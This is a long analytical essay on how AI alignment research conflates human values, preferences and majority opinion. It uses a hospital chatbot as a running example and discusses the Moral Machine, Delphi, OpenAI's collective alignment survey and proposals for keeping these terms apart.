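When citizens disagree, a fair vote can give an institution authority to act without showing that the winning option is best. Richard Wollheim raised a puzzle about voting in *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy* (1962). A voter who supports B but accepts the majority's decision for A seems to think that both A and B ought to happen. One solution is that she can believe B is the better policy and also believe the government now has the authority to carry out A.

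The hospital's survey lacks much of what gives a vote its authority. The respondents didn't know they were making a decision, had no chance to propose reply C, and can't reverse the result next year. A properly organised vote among patients and families could fix these problems and might settle how warm the chatbot's tone should be. But few people think it could authorise the hospital to deceive a patient who had asked for the truth.

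The premise about evidence treats people as judges of a question instead of voters. The Marquis de Condorcet published the relevant theorem in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't show which case applies to the hospital. A shared prejudice also undermines independence, and a thousand people who repeat the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

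Rawls dealt with part of this problem by restricting whose judgements count and when. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed starting from the considered judgements of competent people, who know the relevant facts, are willing to examine their own biases, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He later described reflective equilibrium, a process in which people adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and sometimes give up a judgement that conflicts with a principle they have better reason to keep. On this approach, a 70 per cent majority for reply A is a reason to look for considerations in its favour, but a good argument can outweigh the majority.

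### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should kill when an accident is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed two outcomes. For instance, the car might stay on course and kill pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passengers. The researchers varied nine features of the scenarios, including the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

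Users most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than for elderly ones. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that the preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster that included many Asian countries. Many users were young, male and university-educated, and all had chosen to visit the site, so the results don't represent national populations.

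Awad and colleagues wrote that their findings could contribute to "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". "Acceptable" can mean that people will accept a principle or that they would be right to. The researchers mostly meant it in the first, descriptive sense. They discussed a German ethics commission that had ruled out choosing victims by age. They said policymakers need not follow public opinion, but would have to explain themselves if a car sacrificed children. Awad also told a reporter, "We don't know yet how they should do that", referring to the decisions cars might face. The subtitle of the team's final manuscript was more ambitious and included the phrase "Path to Universal Machine Ethics".

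Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the apparent preference for treating people unequally came from the design of the scenarios. When they let people choose equal treatment, most wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they gave GPT-4o the option of "No preference". The same person could sincerely give both kinds of answer, since someone may want cars to ignore age as a rule but still save the child if forced to choose. A regulator would have to decide which question matters, and couldn't do that by counting answers.

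People's preferences as consumers can differ from their moral judgements as citizens. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that 76 per cent of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers. A manufacturer that followed sales would therefore build a different car from one that followed people's moral judgements, and both could claim to be giving the public what it prefers.

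### Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, judges actions from short descriptions. "Helping a friend" gets "It's good", while "helping a friend spread fake news" gets "It's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes these crowdworkers as primarily educated, white Americans.

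The researchers said they were only describing moral opinion, and that conclusions about how people ought to act would require further arguments. Their wording was less careful in the preprint, where they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In the journal, they wrote that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels.

Some readers took Delphi's verdicts as moral answers. Discover Magazine headlined its article *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine", and visitors soon got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later made users accept terms and conditions before asking questions. By 2025 the researchers said explicitly that Delphi "certainly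 is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide".

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system that produces moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend, and that disclaimers don't change this. They also reject the comparison between averaging moral opinions and a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. Those guesses could be checked against the ox's actual weight, whereas average moral opinion often just reflects the status quo, and they point out that majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma people. They describe deriving moral rules from existing opinions as "populism without democracy", and think ethics develops through debate and dissent, which an average leaves out.

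A pollster can predict that most Americans would call an action wrong without calling it wrong herself, so the claim that any such system is normative is too strong. But Delphi's output was "It's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion it was predicting, so the objection does apply to the system that people used. The comparison with guessing an ox's weight is less decisive. A moral realist could say that moral questions have correct answers too, and that the real difficulty is the lack of an independent way to check the crowd's answers. In that case, nobody can use the crowd's record to show that its errors cancel out.

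Talat and colleagues also found that Delphi's outputs mix different kinds of judgement. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", though doing so is unwise but hardly immoral. The same words could therefore express a moral objection in one case and medical advice in another, whether or not the crowd was right.

To test Delphi for bias, the researchers needed a standard from outside the data. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, and counted an error whenever Delphi denied that a group had a right. They also trained a version called Delphi+ on extra judgements, many of them about social justice.

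| Wording of the prompt | Errors by Delphi | Errors by Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor people **have** the right to own property" | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| "Poor people **should have** the right to own property" | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A system meant only to predict what crowdworkers think would succeed by accurately predicting their prejudices. Calling those predictions errors requires the premise that everyone should have these rights. Jiang and colleagues state this premise openly and defend combining crowd judgements with principles, as Rawls did. They also built a version of Delphi that combines its predictions with ten principles from Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, such as "do not kill". This version handled a set of deliberately difficult cases better than the original, but agreed slightly less with the crowdworkers' labels. Where the principles overrule the crowd, the verdict's justification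 depends on Gert's arguments rather than on how many people agree.

### OpenAI's survey on how models should behave

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey linked directly to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries who could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer.

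OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that applied it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of the Spec.

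Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. A person read the responses and drafted some, and a model proposed others, keeping those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method treats closer agreement as an improvement, which is reasonable if the aim is to represent these participants, but it would also favour a harmful amendment if they preferred it.

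OpenAI's staff accepted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". They noted that participants had judged single responses without considering wider risks, such as political persuasion on a large scale. So the survey was advisory, and the company kept the authority to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise with the same arrangement. In June 2023, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked priorities for AI safety, and OpenAI promised to consider the results and respond to them.

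OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Survey participants who can't set the questions or overrule the company don't have that control, though their answers can inform the people who do. OpenAI acknowledges concerns about legitimacy and says it did not check its final proposals with the participants. Their written explanations may be more useful than the 80 per cent figure, because staff who disagree with a majority can still learn from its reasons.

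### The same step in value sensitive design

Design researchers face the same problem when they move from interviews to recommendations. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design risks committing the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore introduced that term for the mistake of defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant, but critics often use it for any unexplained step from facts to moral conclusions. A design team takes such a step when it concludes that a design ought to support something because stakeholders care about it. Manders-Huits thought the method needed an explicit ethical theory to justify that step.

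In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman calls the method "principled" because it gives some values moral standing regardless of who accepts them, so stakeholders can be wrong. This answers the charge that the method reduces ethics to opinion, but it doesn't tell a team which values have that standing or what to do when two of them conflict. A team could quote the principle and still build whatever its interviewees asked for.

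Van de Poel warns that powerful stakeholders may accept a negotiated compromise that is still morally unacceptable. He also suggests looking for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a design without agreeing on the values behind it. A doctor who cares about accuracy and a daughter who cares about her father's comfort might both want a hospital's chatbot to offer a meeting with a nurse. The hospital can act on their agreement, but that agreement doesn't justify the feature to a patient nobody consulted.

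In *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments* (2018), Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren took up the call for a theory, arguing that without one, designers can't distinguish genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences or justify trading one value against another. They recommended a mid-level theory, whose principles people can accept even if they disagree about the foundations of ethics. Medical ethics has principles of this kind, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm.

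A mid-level theory would give the hospital's team a reason to listen to the father even if most families preferred to speak for him. The team would still have to use judgment, because respecting his autonomy and avoiding harm could favour different replies, and critics could still reject the theory. But the team would have to state its moral premise, which the father's family could then dispute.

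## How alignment papers use the terms, and proposals for keeping them apart

Jacobs and Huldtgren want design teams to state the moral premises behind their choices. Alignment papers often lack even a definition of "values". Three reviews have found loose usage in different samples of papers, and several writers have proposed ways to keep values, preferences and norms apart.

### What three reviews found

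For their August 2026 review, Smart and colleagues started from four influential works on training models with human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these works, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 that treat values as a central subject. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers | Kappa |
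|---|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't define or describe values** | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| **Treats values as measurable** | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| **Lets preferences stand in for values** | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| **Relies on maximising utility** | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| **Doesn't say which people's values** | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |

The main finding, in the top row, has the weakest agreement, at 75 per cent. This is only a modest improvement on random answers in the same proportions, which would agree about 67 per cent of the time. The question is hard to judge. If a paper's stated goal is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, one reader might count this as a description of values, while another might see only three undefined words.

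Some of the review's other figures are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at about 85 per cent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70 per cent. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers that used human raters did not. Both can't be right, because even if all 94 papers used human raters, only about 22 would have given the number.

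The way they chose papers also favours preferences. Researchers who cite the main works on human feedback are likely to use it themselves, and Smart and colleagues say that the 87 per cent figure is unsurprising because RLHF involves maximising utility by design. The readers also had to classify each paper's values as revealed preferences, prescribed principles, or neither. Researchers who trained a model on rater labels would probably have their paper counted under preferences even if they denied, as Ouyang and colleagues did, that the labels represented human values in general. The 82 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of the methods researchers use than of what they believe about values.

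Dönmez and Falenska searched more widely, starting with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They used keyword searches, automatic sorting and a reading by three annotators to narrow these to 281 papers about whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. The annotators recorded each paper's alignment target, the behaviour its authors wanted, such as avoiding toxic language. Their most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not clearly state a target.

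That label describes abstracts, and some of these papers may specify their targets precisely later on. Dönmez and Falenska also left "norm" out of their search terms because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so they may have missed some work on social norms. But they closely read all 66 papers in the groups concerned with values, morality and culture, and the vagueness extended beyond the abstracts. Some researchers used an established questionnaire or theory, while others used "values" to mean written principles, patterns in ratings, directions in a model's internal activity, or the priorities of stakeholders.

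McKinlay and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for computer science research published up to November 2023, and added more papers from bibliographies. They analysed parts of 172 papers and the full text of 85. They observed that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI system should be aligned with, but they didn't count how often. One person did all the coding, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. They found this loose usage even though they tried to select papers whose authors attempted to define value alignment, which should have produced a sample with unusually careful terminology.

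They suggest treating values as the most general of the three. People form goals by applying their values to a situation, and their preferences between options depend on both. The daughter in the hospital case might value honesty, form the goal of giving her father a true answer, and so prefer the candid reply B to the warm reply A. McKinlay and colleagues warn that we can't always tell from a goal which values led to it.

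Together, the reviews make it likely that loose usage is common in several parts of the field. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, and all three samples end before 2026. None of the teams tested whether undefined terms led anyone to a false conclusion. Researchers can leave "values" undefined in an introduction and then claim only that raters preferred their model's outputs, and that claim may well be true.

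### Six ways to do what the daughter wants

Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. Suppose the daughter types, "Write Dad a text saying his scan was clear." She wants him to sleep tonight. On earlier evenings she asked for several drafts and sent only the ones about his garden. She doesn't know the doctor gave him the result this morning, and she hasn't slept for two nights.

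| What the system follows | What it would write |
|---|---|
| **Instructions:** what she tells it to do | The false text |
| **Expressed intentions:** what she means it to do | Something soothing, which need not mention the scan |
| **Revealed preferences:** what her behaviour suggests she prefers | A text about the garden |
| **Informed or ideal preferences:** what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | A text asking how he feels after talking to the doctor |
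| **Interests:** what is best for her | Advice to go to bed and let her brother sit with their father |
| **Values:** what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | A gentle but true text, with an explanation of why it won't write the false one |

A company that advertises a chatbot as "doing what users want" could mean any of the first four rows. The first five rows concern the daughter, who is the user. Her father's claim to the truth counts in its own right only in the last row.

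Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to use. They quote his definition of values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad", but a developer can't collect such facts in a survey. There is also a tension in his account, because it treats values both as facts about what is good (normative values) and as what "an individual or society defines" as moral (held values), and the two can differ.

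Gabriel's own proposal avoids some of this difficulty. He asks developers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality. Developers could at least begin by consulting people, although this would show them what people can accept, not what is good. His list is most useful for identifying which kind of claim somebody is making. It doesn't provide a way to measure any of the six, and a team could adopt his word "values" while still collecting only rater labels.

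### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the central place of preferences in alignment research. It calls the dominant view the preferentist approach, a term borrowed from the philosophy of welfare, and divides it into four theses.

| Thesis | What it implies for the hospital |
|---|---|
| People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences | The daughter's choices reveal what she prefers, apart from occasional slips |
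| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard | The chatbot should rank every possible reply on one scale |
| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | The chatbot should give the daughter the reply she ranks highest |
| Aligning a system with several people means satisfying their combined preferences | The chatbot should give the reply that does best when the hospital pools everyone's rankings |

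A person can accept some of these theses without the others. For example, an economist may model shoppers as maximising utility without thinking that a machine ought to give them whatever they choose. The first thesis is descriptive, while the last two concern what AI systems should do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have objections to all four. Against the first, they argue that choices are poor evidence of preferences without a good theory of human error. Engineers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that the probability of a choice *c* depends on its expected utility as follows:

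P(*c*) ∝ e^(β × E[U(*c*)])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. For two replies with known utilities and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If 70 per cent of raters choose A, we can infer only that β multiplied by the difference in utility is about 0.85. Reliable raters and a small difference in utility would fit this result as well as unreliable raters and a large difference.

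| β | Utility of A minus utility of B | What the raters would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | They prefer A and choose fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | They prefer A by ten times as much but choose very unreliably |
| −1 | −0.85 | They prefer B and tend to choose against their own preference |

Nobody thinks that raters are like the people in the last row, who act against their own preferences. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general rule of favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule such people out. Ruling them out requires other knowledge of what people are like.

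Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences alone leaves out what produced them. They add that expected-utility theory places no moral limits on preferences. A man who consistently ranks other people's pain above their comfort can satisfy all its axioms.

They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. Two programs on the same hospital ward could then need different rules. Patients, families and staff might agree that a chatbot for families should pass questions about prognosis to a doctor, and that a translation program should translate the doctor's prognosis faithfully, even if the patient's son would like it softened. A developer who trained both programs on what relatives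 prefer could end up with a translator that misleads patients.

Under this proposal, raters would still assess replies, but they would judge whether a reply meets an agreed standard, not which of two replies they like better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for mixing these two kinds of judgement.

One objection is that a role can have clear standards and still be a bad one. A debt collector's chatbot could follow every convention of the trade while frightening people who owe very little. The requirement of agreement is supposed to prevent this, since debtors also have a stake in the system. However, actual negotiations seldom include everyone affected or end with everyone agreeing. If the test is instead what all parties could reasonably accept, somebody has to decide what is reasonable, which is a normative judgement that no vote has settled.

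Roles also provide less guidance for a general-purpose assistant, which may help with tasks as different as a tax return and a eulogy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as its standard. People who disagree about values will probably also disagree about what makes an assistant good, so at this level the proposal leaves much of the dispute unresolved. For narrower systems such as the translator, it gives developers something definite to negotiate about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their wide-ranging paper as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one of its claims.

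### Thick models of value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves open how a computer should store a value or a standard. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares an author with it, addresses that question. It argues that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and that there is no way to separate them.

One alternative is to write values down as sentences, as in a constitution. *Full-Stack Alignment* finds this inadequate too, because no structure connects the sentences. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or just explain the ideas.

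The paper recommends "thick models of value" instead. These are structured ways of representing values and norms, with rules about what can count as one. The paper compares the rules to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they talk about. The rules might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, or that a norm be one that some community practises. They might also require evidence that a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. The word "thick" refers partly to Williams's thick concepts, such as "cruel", and partly to the anthropological practice of describing what an action means to the people involved as well as how it looks.

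Klingefjord and colleagues designed the most developed example. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because the first is merely a condition of eating there.

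Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has four steps:

1. A participant reads a request that someone might send to a chatbot and considers how the chatbot should respond.
2. A language model interviews her about what she would pay attention to when choosing a response, and summarises this on a "values card".
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value would be wiser to follow in that situation.
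4. A program combines these judgements into a moral graph, with arrows pointing from each value to those that participants thought wiser, and identifies the values that come out on top.

On the ward, a relative might first say that the chatbot should never mention death. In the interview, she might explain that she would watch for signs of how much her father wanted to know. Her card would describe that attention to his wishes, and other participants could compare it with a card about keeping him cheerful. Their ranking would apply only to this kind of situation, and they could rank the same two cards differently for a child having a tooth out.

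Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one about abortion. They reported that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented and that 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, although the researchers had not named anyone as an expert. In the abortion case, these included values from women who had sought advice about having an abortion.

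These results suggest that people accept the procedure, which is useful if the aim is legitimacy. They don't show that the winning values are wise, since an arrow in the graph records only that participants judged one value wiser than another. The study didn't train a model, so it provides no evidence that a chatbot trained on a moral graph would behave better. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

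Another problem is that the interviews, which are designed to filter out slogans and ideological positions, may also filter out values that participants sincerely hold. One request to the chatbot came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants initially wanted the chatbot to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. After reflection, they spoke of helping her to consult trusted people with more life experience, or to connect the choice to her own faith. This may be what they cared about all along, but a devout participant could reply that obedience to scripture is itself the value, not a slogan for something else. If the interview replaces commitments that others reject with ones they can accept, it will produce agreement partly by changing what people are agreeing about.

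Klingefjord and colleagues can answer that participants overwhelmingly endorsed their own cards. That is good evidence that the cards didn't simply misrepresent them, although people may approve a sympathetic summary that leaves out what they would have to defend. A stronger test would be to show each participant her original statement and her card some weeks later and ask which she wants a chatbot to follow.

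### A specification in four parts

Dönmez and Falenska make a more modest proposal. They don't recommend one theory of value for everybody, but ask researchers to specify four things: the target behaviour, the normative concept that makes it desirable, the method for modelling and testing it, and the theoretical framework that justifies these choices. The normative concept may be a value, a moral judgement or a social norm. A hospital that wanted its chatbot to respect the customs of the ward might complete the specification like this:

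| Part | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| **Alignment target** | When a relative asks about breaking bad news, the chatbot mentions that families here usually wait for the doctor |
| **Normative concept** | A social norm among families and staff on this ward |
| **Methodology** | An anonymous survey of what families do and what they think others expect, followed by tests of the chatbot's replies |
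| **Theoretical framework** | Bicchieri's account of social norms, with the hospital's reasons for supporting this one |

The separate rows make some mistakes easier to notice. If the team had collected only choices between replies A and B, its method would not match its normative concept, because those choices don't show what families expect of one another. Writing "safety" in the second row would also be a mistake, because Dönmez and Falenska class safety, fairness and low toxicity as targets. A team that names one of these still has to say what makes it desirable and for whom.

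They also recommend that researchers who have data only about general preferences should not claim to have studied "human values" unless they can justify inferring values from those preferences. Teams should state whose judgements the data represent, how they handled disagreement, and how widely they expect their findings to apply. Different theories suit individuals and populations. Schwartz's values could help a system describe the tensions in one person's priorities, while national survey dimensions support only tentative expectations about a population.

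A team can fill in all four rows and still give poor answers. It could name Schwartz's theory but ignore the ranking of values that the theory depends on, as some researchers who label text do. A company could also clearly specify an objectionable aim. Dönmez and Falenska accept that their framework can't settle which norms or values should govern a system. The framework makes that choice visible, but this helps critics only if somebody publishes the specification and the critics can influence the result. It is still the easiest of the proposals discussed here to adopt, because researchers can apply it to the methods they already use.

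### Arguments for leaving the terms alone

Some defenders of preference methods think that the critics underestimate utility functions. If the daughter cares about honesty, an analyst can include honesty in the description of each outcome. Let *c* be 1 if her father is calm and 0 if he isn't, and let *d* be 1 if she deceives him and 0 if she doesn't. One possible function is

*u* = *c* − 2*d*

Telling her father the truth and upsetting him gets 0, while calming him with a lie gets −1, so this function represents someone who would rather upset her father than deceive him. An analyst could add terms for keeping promises, following a custom or treating her brother fairly. In principle, the same approach works for any concern that leaves her preferences consistent. *Full-Stack Alignment* concedes that such functions can represent concern for others and behaviour that depends on norms or social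 roles.

This is a good answer to the claim that utility functions can only represent selfish or trivial wants, but it has limits. A single function can't represent incommensurable options like those of Sartre's student. The analyst also had to know that deception mattered before including *d*. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that representing people's reasons in this way would take an impractically large number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no features, for example, can combine in more than a million ways.

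Even if a model can generalise from examples without a separate entry for each combination, the examples still have to distinguish the features. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher would have to ask about cases such as telling the truth when it hurts or keeping a promise under pressure, and choosing those cases requires some idea of what integrity is. So a particular reward model may not represent the daughter's concern for honesty, even though a utility function could.

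Another argument is that a loose term helps people from different fields work together. *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, describes how amateur collectors, trappers and professional zoologists built up a museum's collection in Berkeley, although they wanted different things from the same animals. Star and Griesemer called such shared things boundary objects, which are vague enough for everyone to use and specific enough for each group's own work. "Human values" may do something similar. A philosopher, a designer and an engineer can all join a project on human values, but one on "the stated preferences of paid raters" might attract only the engineer.

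But the museum's success also depended on precise records. Its director gave collectors standard methods for recording where and when they caught each animal, so that zoologists could use the specimens later. A project on human values could similarly have a broad title but give exact definitions wherever someone reports a result.

Some writers deliberately leave open what "values" means. Jan Leike and colleagues claimed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided people could supply enough feedback. Collin Burns and colleagues wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that researchers could postpone hard questions about human values and still align a model used for research well enough to avoid catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an entry on the website Arbital, used "value" as a placeholder for whatever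 the speaker thinks ultimately matters. This lets people who disagree about ethics work together on a technical problem they all need to solve, such as how to stop a powerful system from ignoring correction.

That seems reasonable for problems that arise under almost any view of what is good, but less convincing where the method itself favours some views over others. Leike and colleagues' condition about feedback depends on decisions about who gives the feedback, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. The evidence on reward models suggests that even when engineers make these decisions by default, they can change which reply wins.

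Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues make the opposite case in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023). In political theory, an empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally behind, such as "freedom" in an election campaign. They argue that "alignment" works like this, and call it a "rhetorical placeholder for an aspirational conceptualisation" (quoted by Smart and colleagues). They therefore want researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour matter, how they define those aspects, and who decided.

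Yudkowsky and Kirk and colleagues both describe placeholders, so they disagree less than they first appear to. A placeholder is harmless until someone draws a conclusion that requires a definite meaning nobody has supplied. An engineer who tells a colleague over lunch that a reward model "captures values" doesn't need to be asked what that means. Smart and colleagues give a possible example of the harmful case. They say that the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives, relied on the company's claim that its Constitutional AI method makes models "value-aligned", and that nobody had independently evaluated the claim. If this account is right, an official could have asked which values Anthropic meant, whose they were and how it had tested for them.

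A writer can keep the familiar words and still answer those questions where a claim matters. The table below shows how to do this for four common sentences, using the hospital chatbot and invented figures.

| Common sentence | A claim that someone could check or dispute | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Our reward model captures human values." | "On new pairs of replies, our reward model agreed with the choices of our 40 paid raters, who were following the hospital's guidelines, 73 per cent of the time." | Descriptive |
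| "Users prefer the new version." | "Of 200 relatives who tried both versions, 120 said in a survey that the new one was more helpful." | Descriptive |
| "The chatbot follows the ward's norms." | "In an anonymous survey, most families on this ward said that relatives wait for the doctor and expect one another to. The chatbot suggested waiting in 90 of 100 test conversations." | Descriptive |
| "The chatbot should reflect human values." | "The chatbot ought not to help anyone mislead a patient about his illness, because a patient who asks is entitled to the truth. We, the ethics committee, base this on argument and have not measured how many people agree." | Normative |
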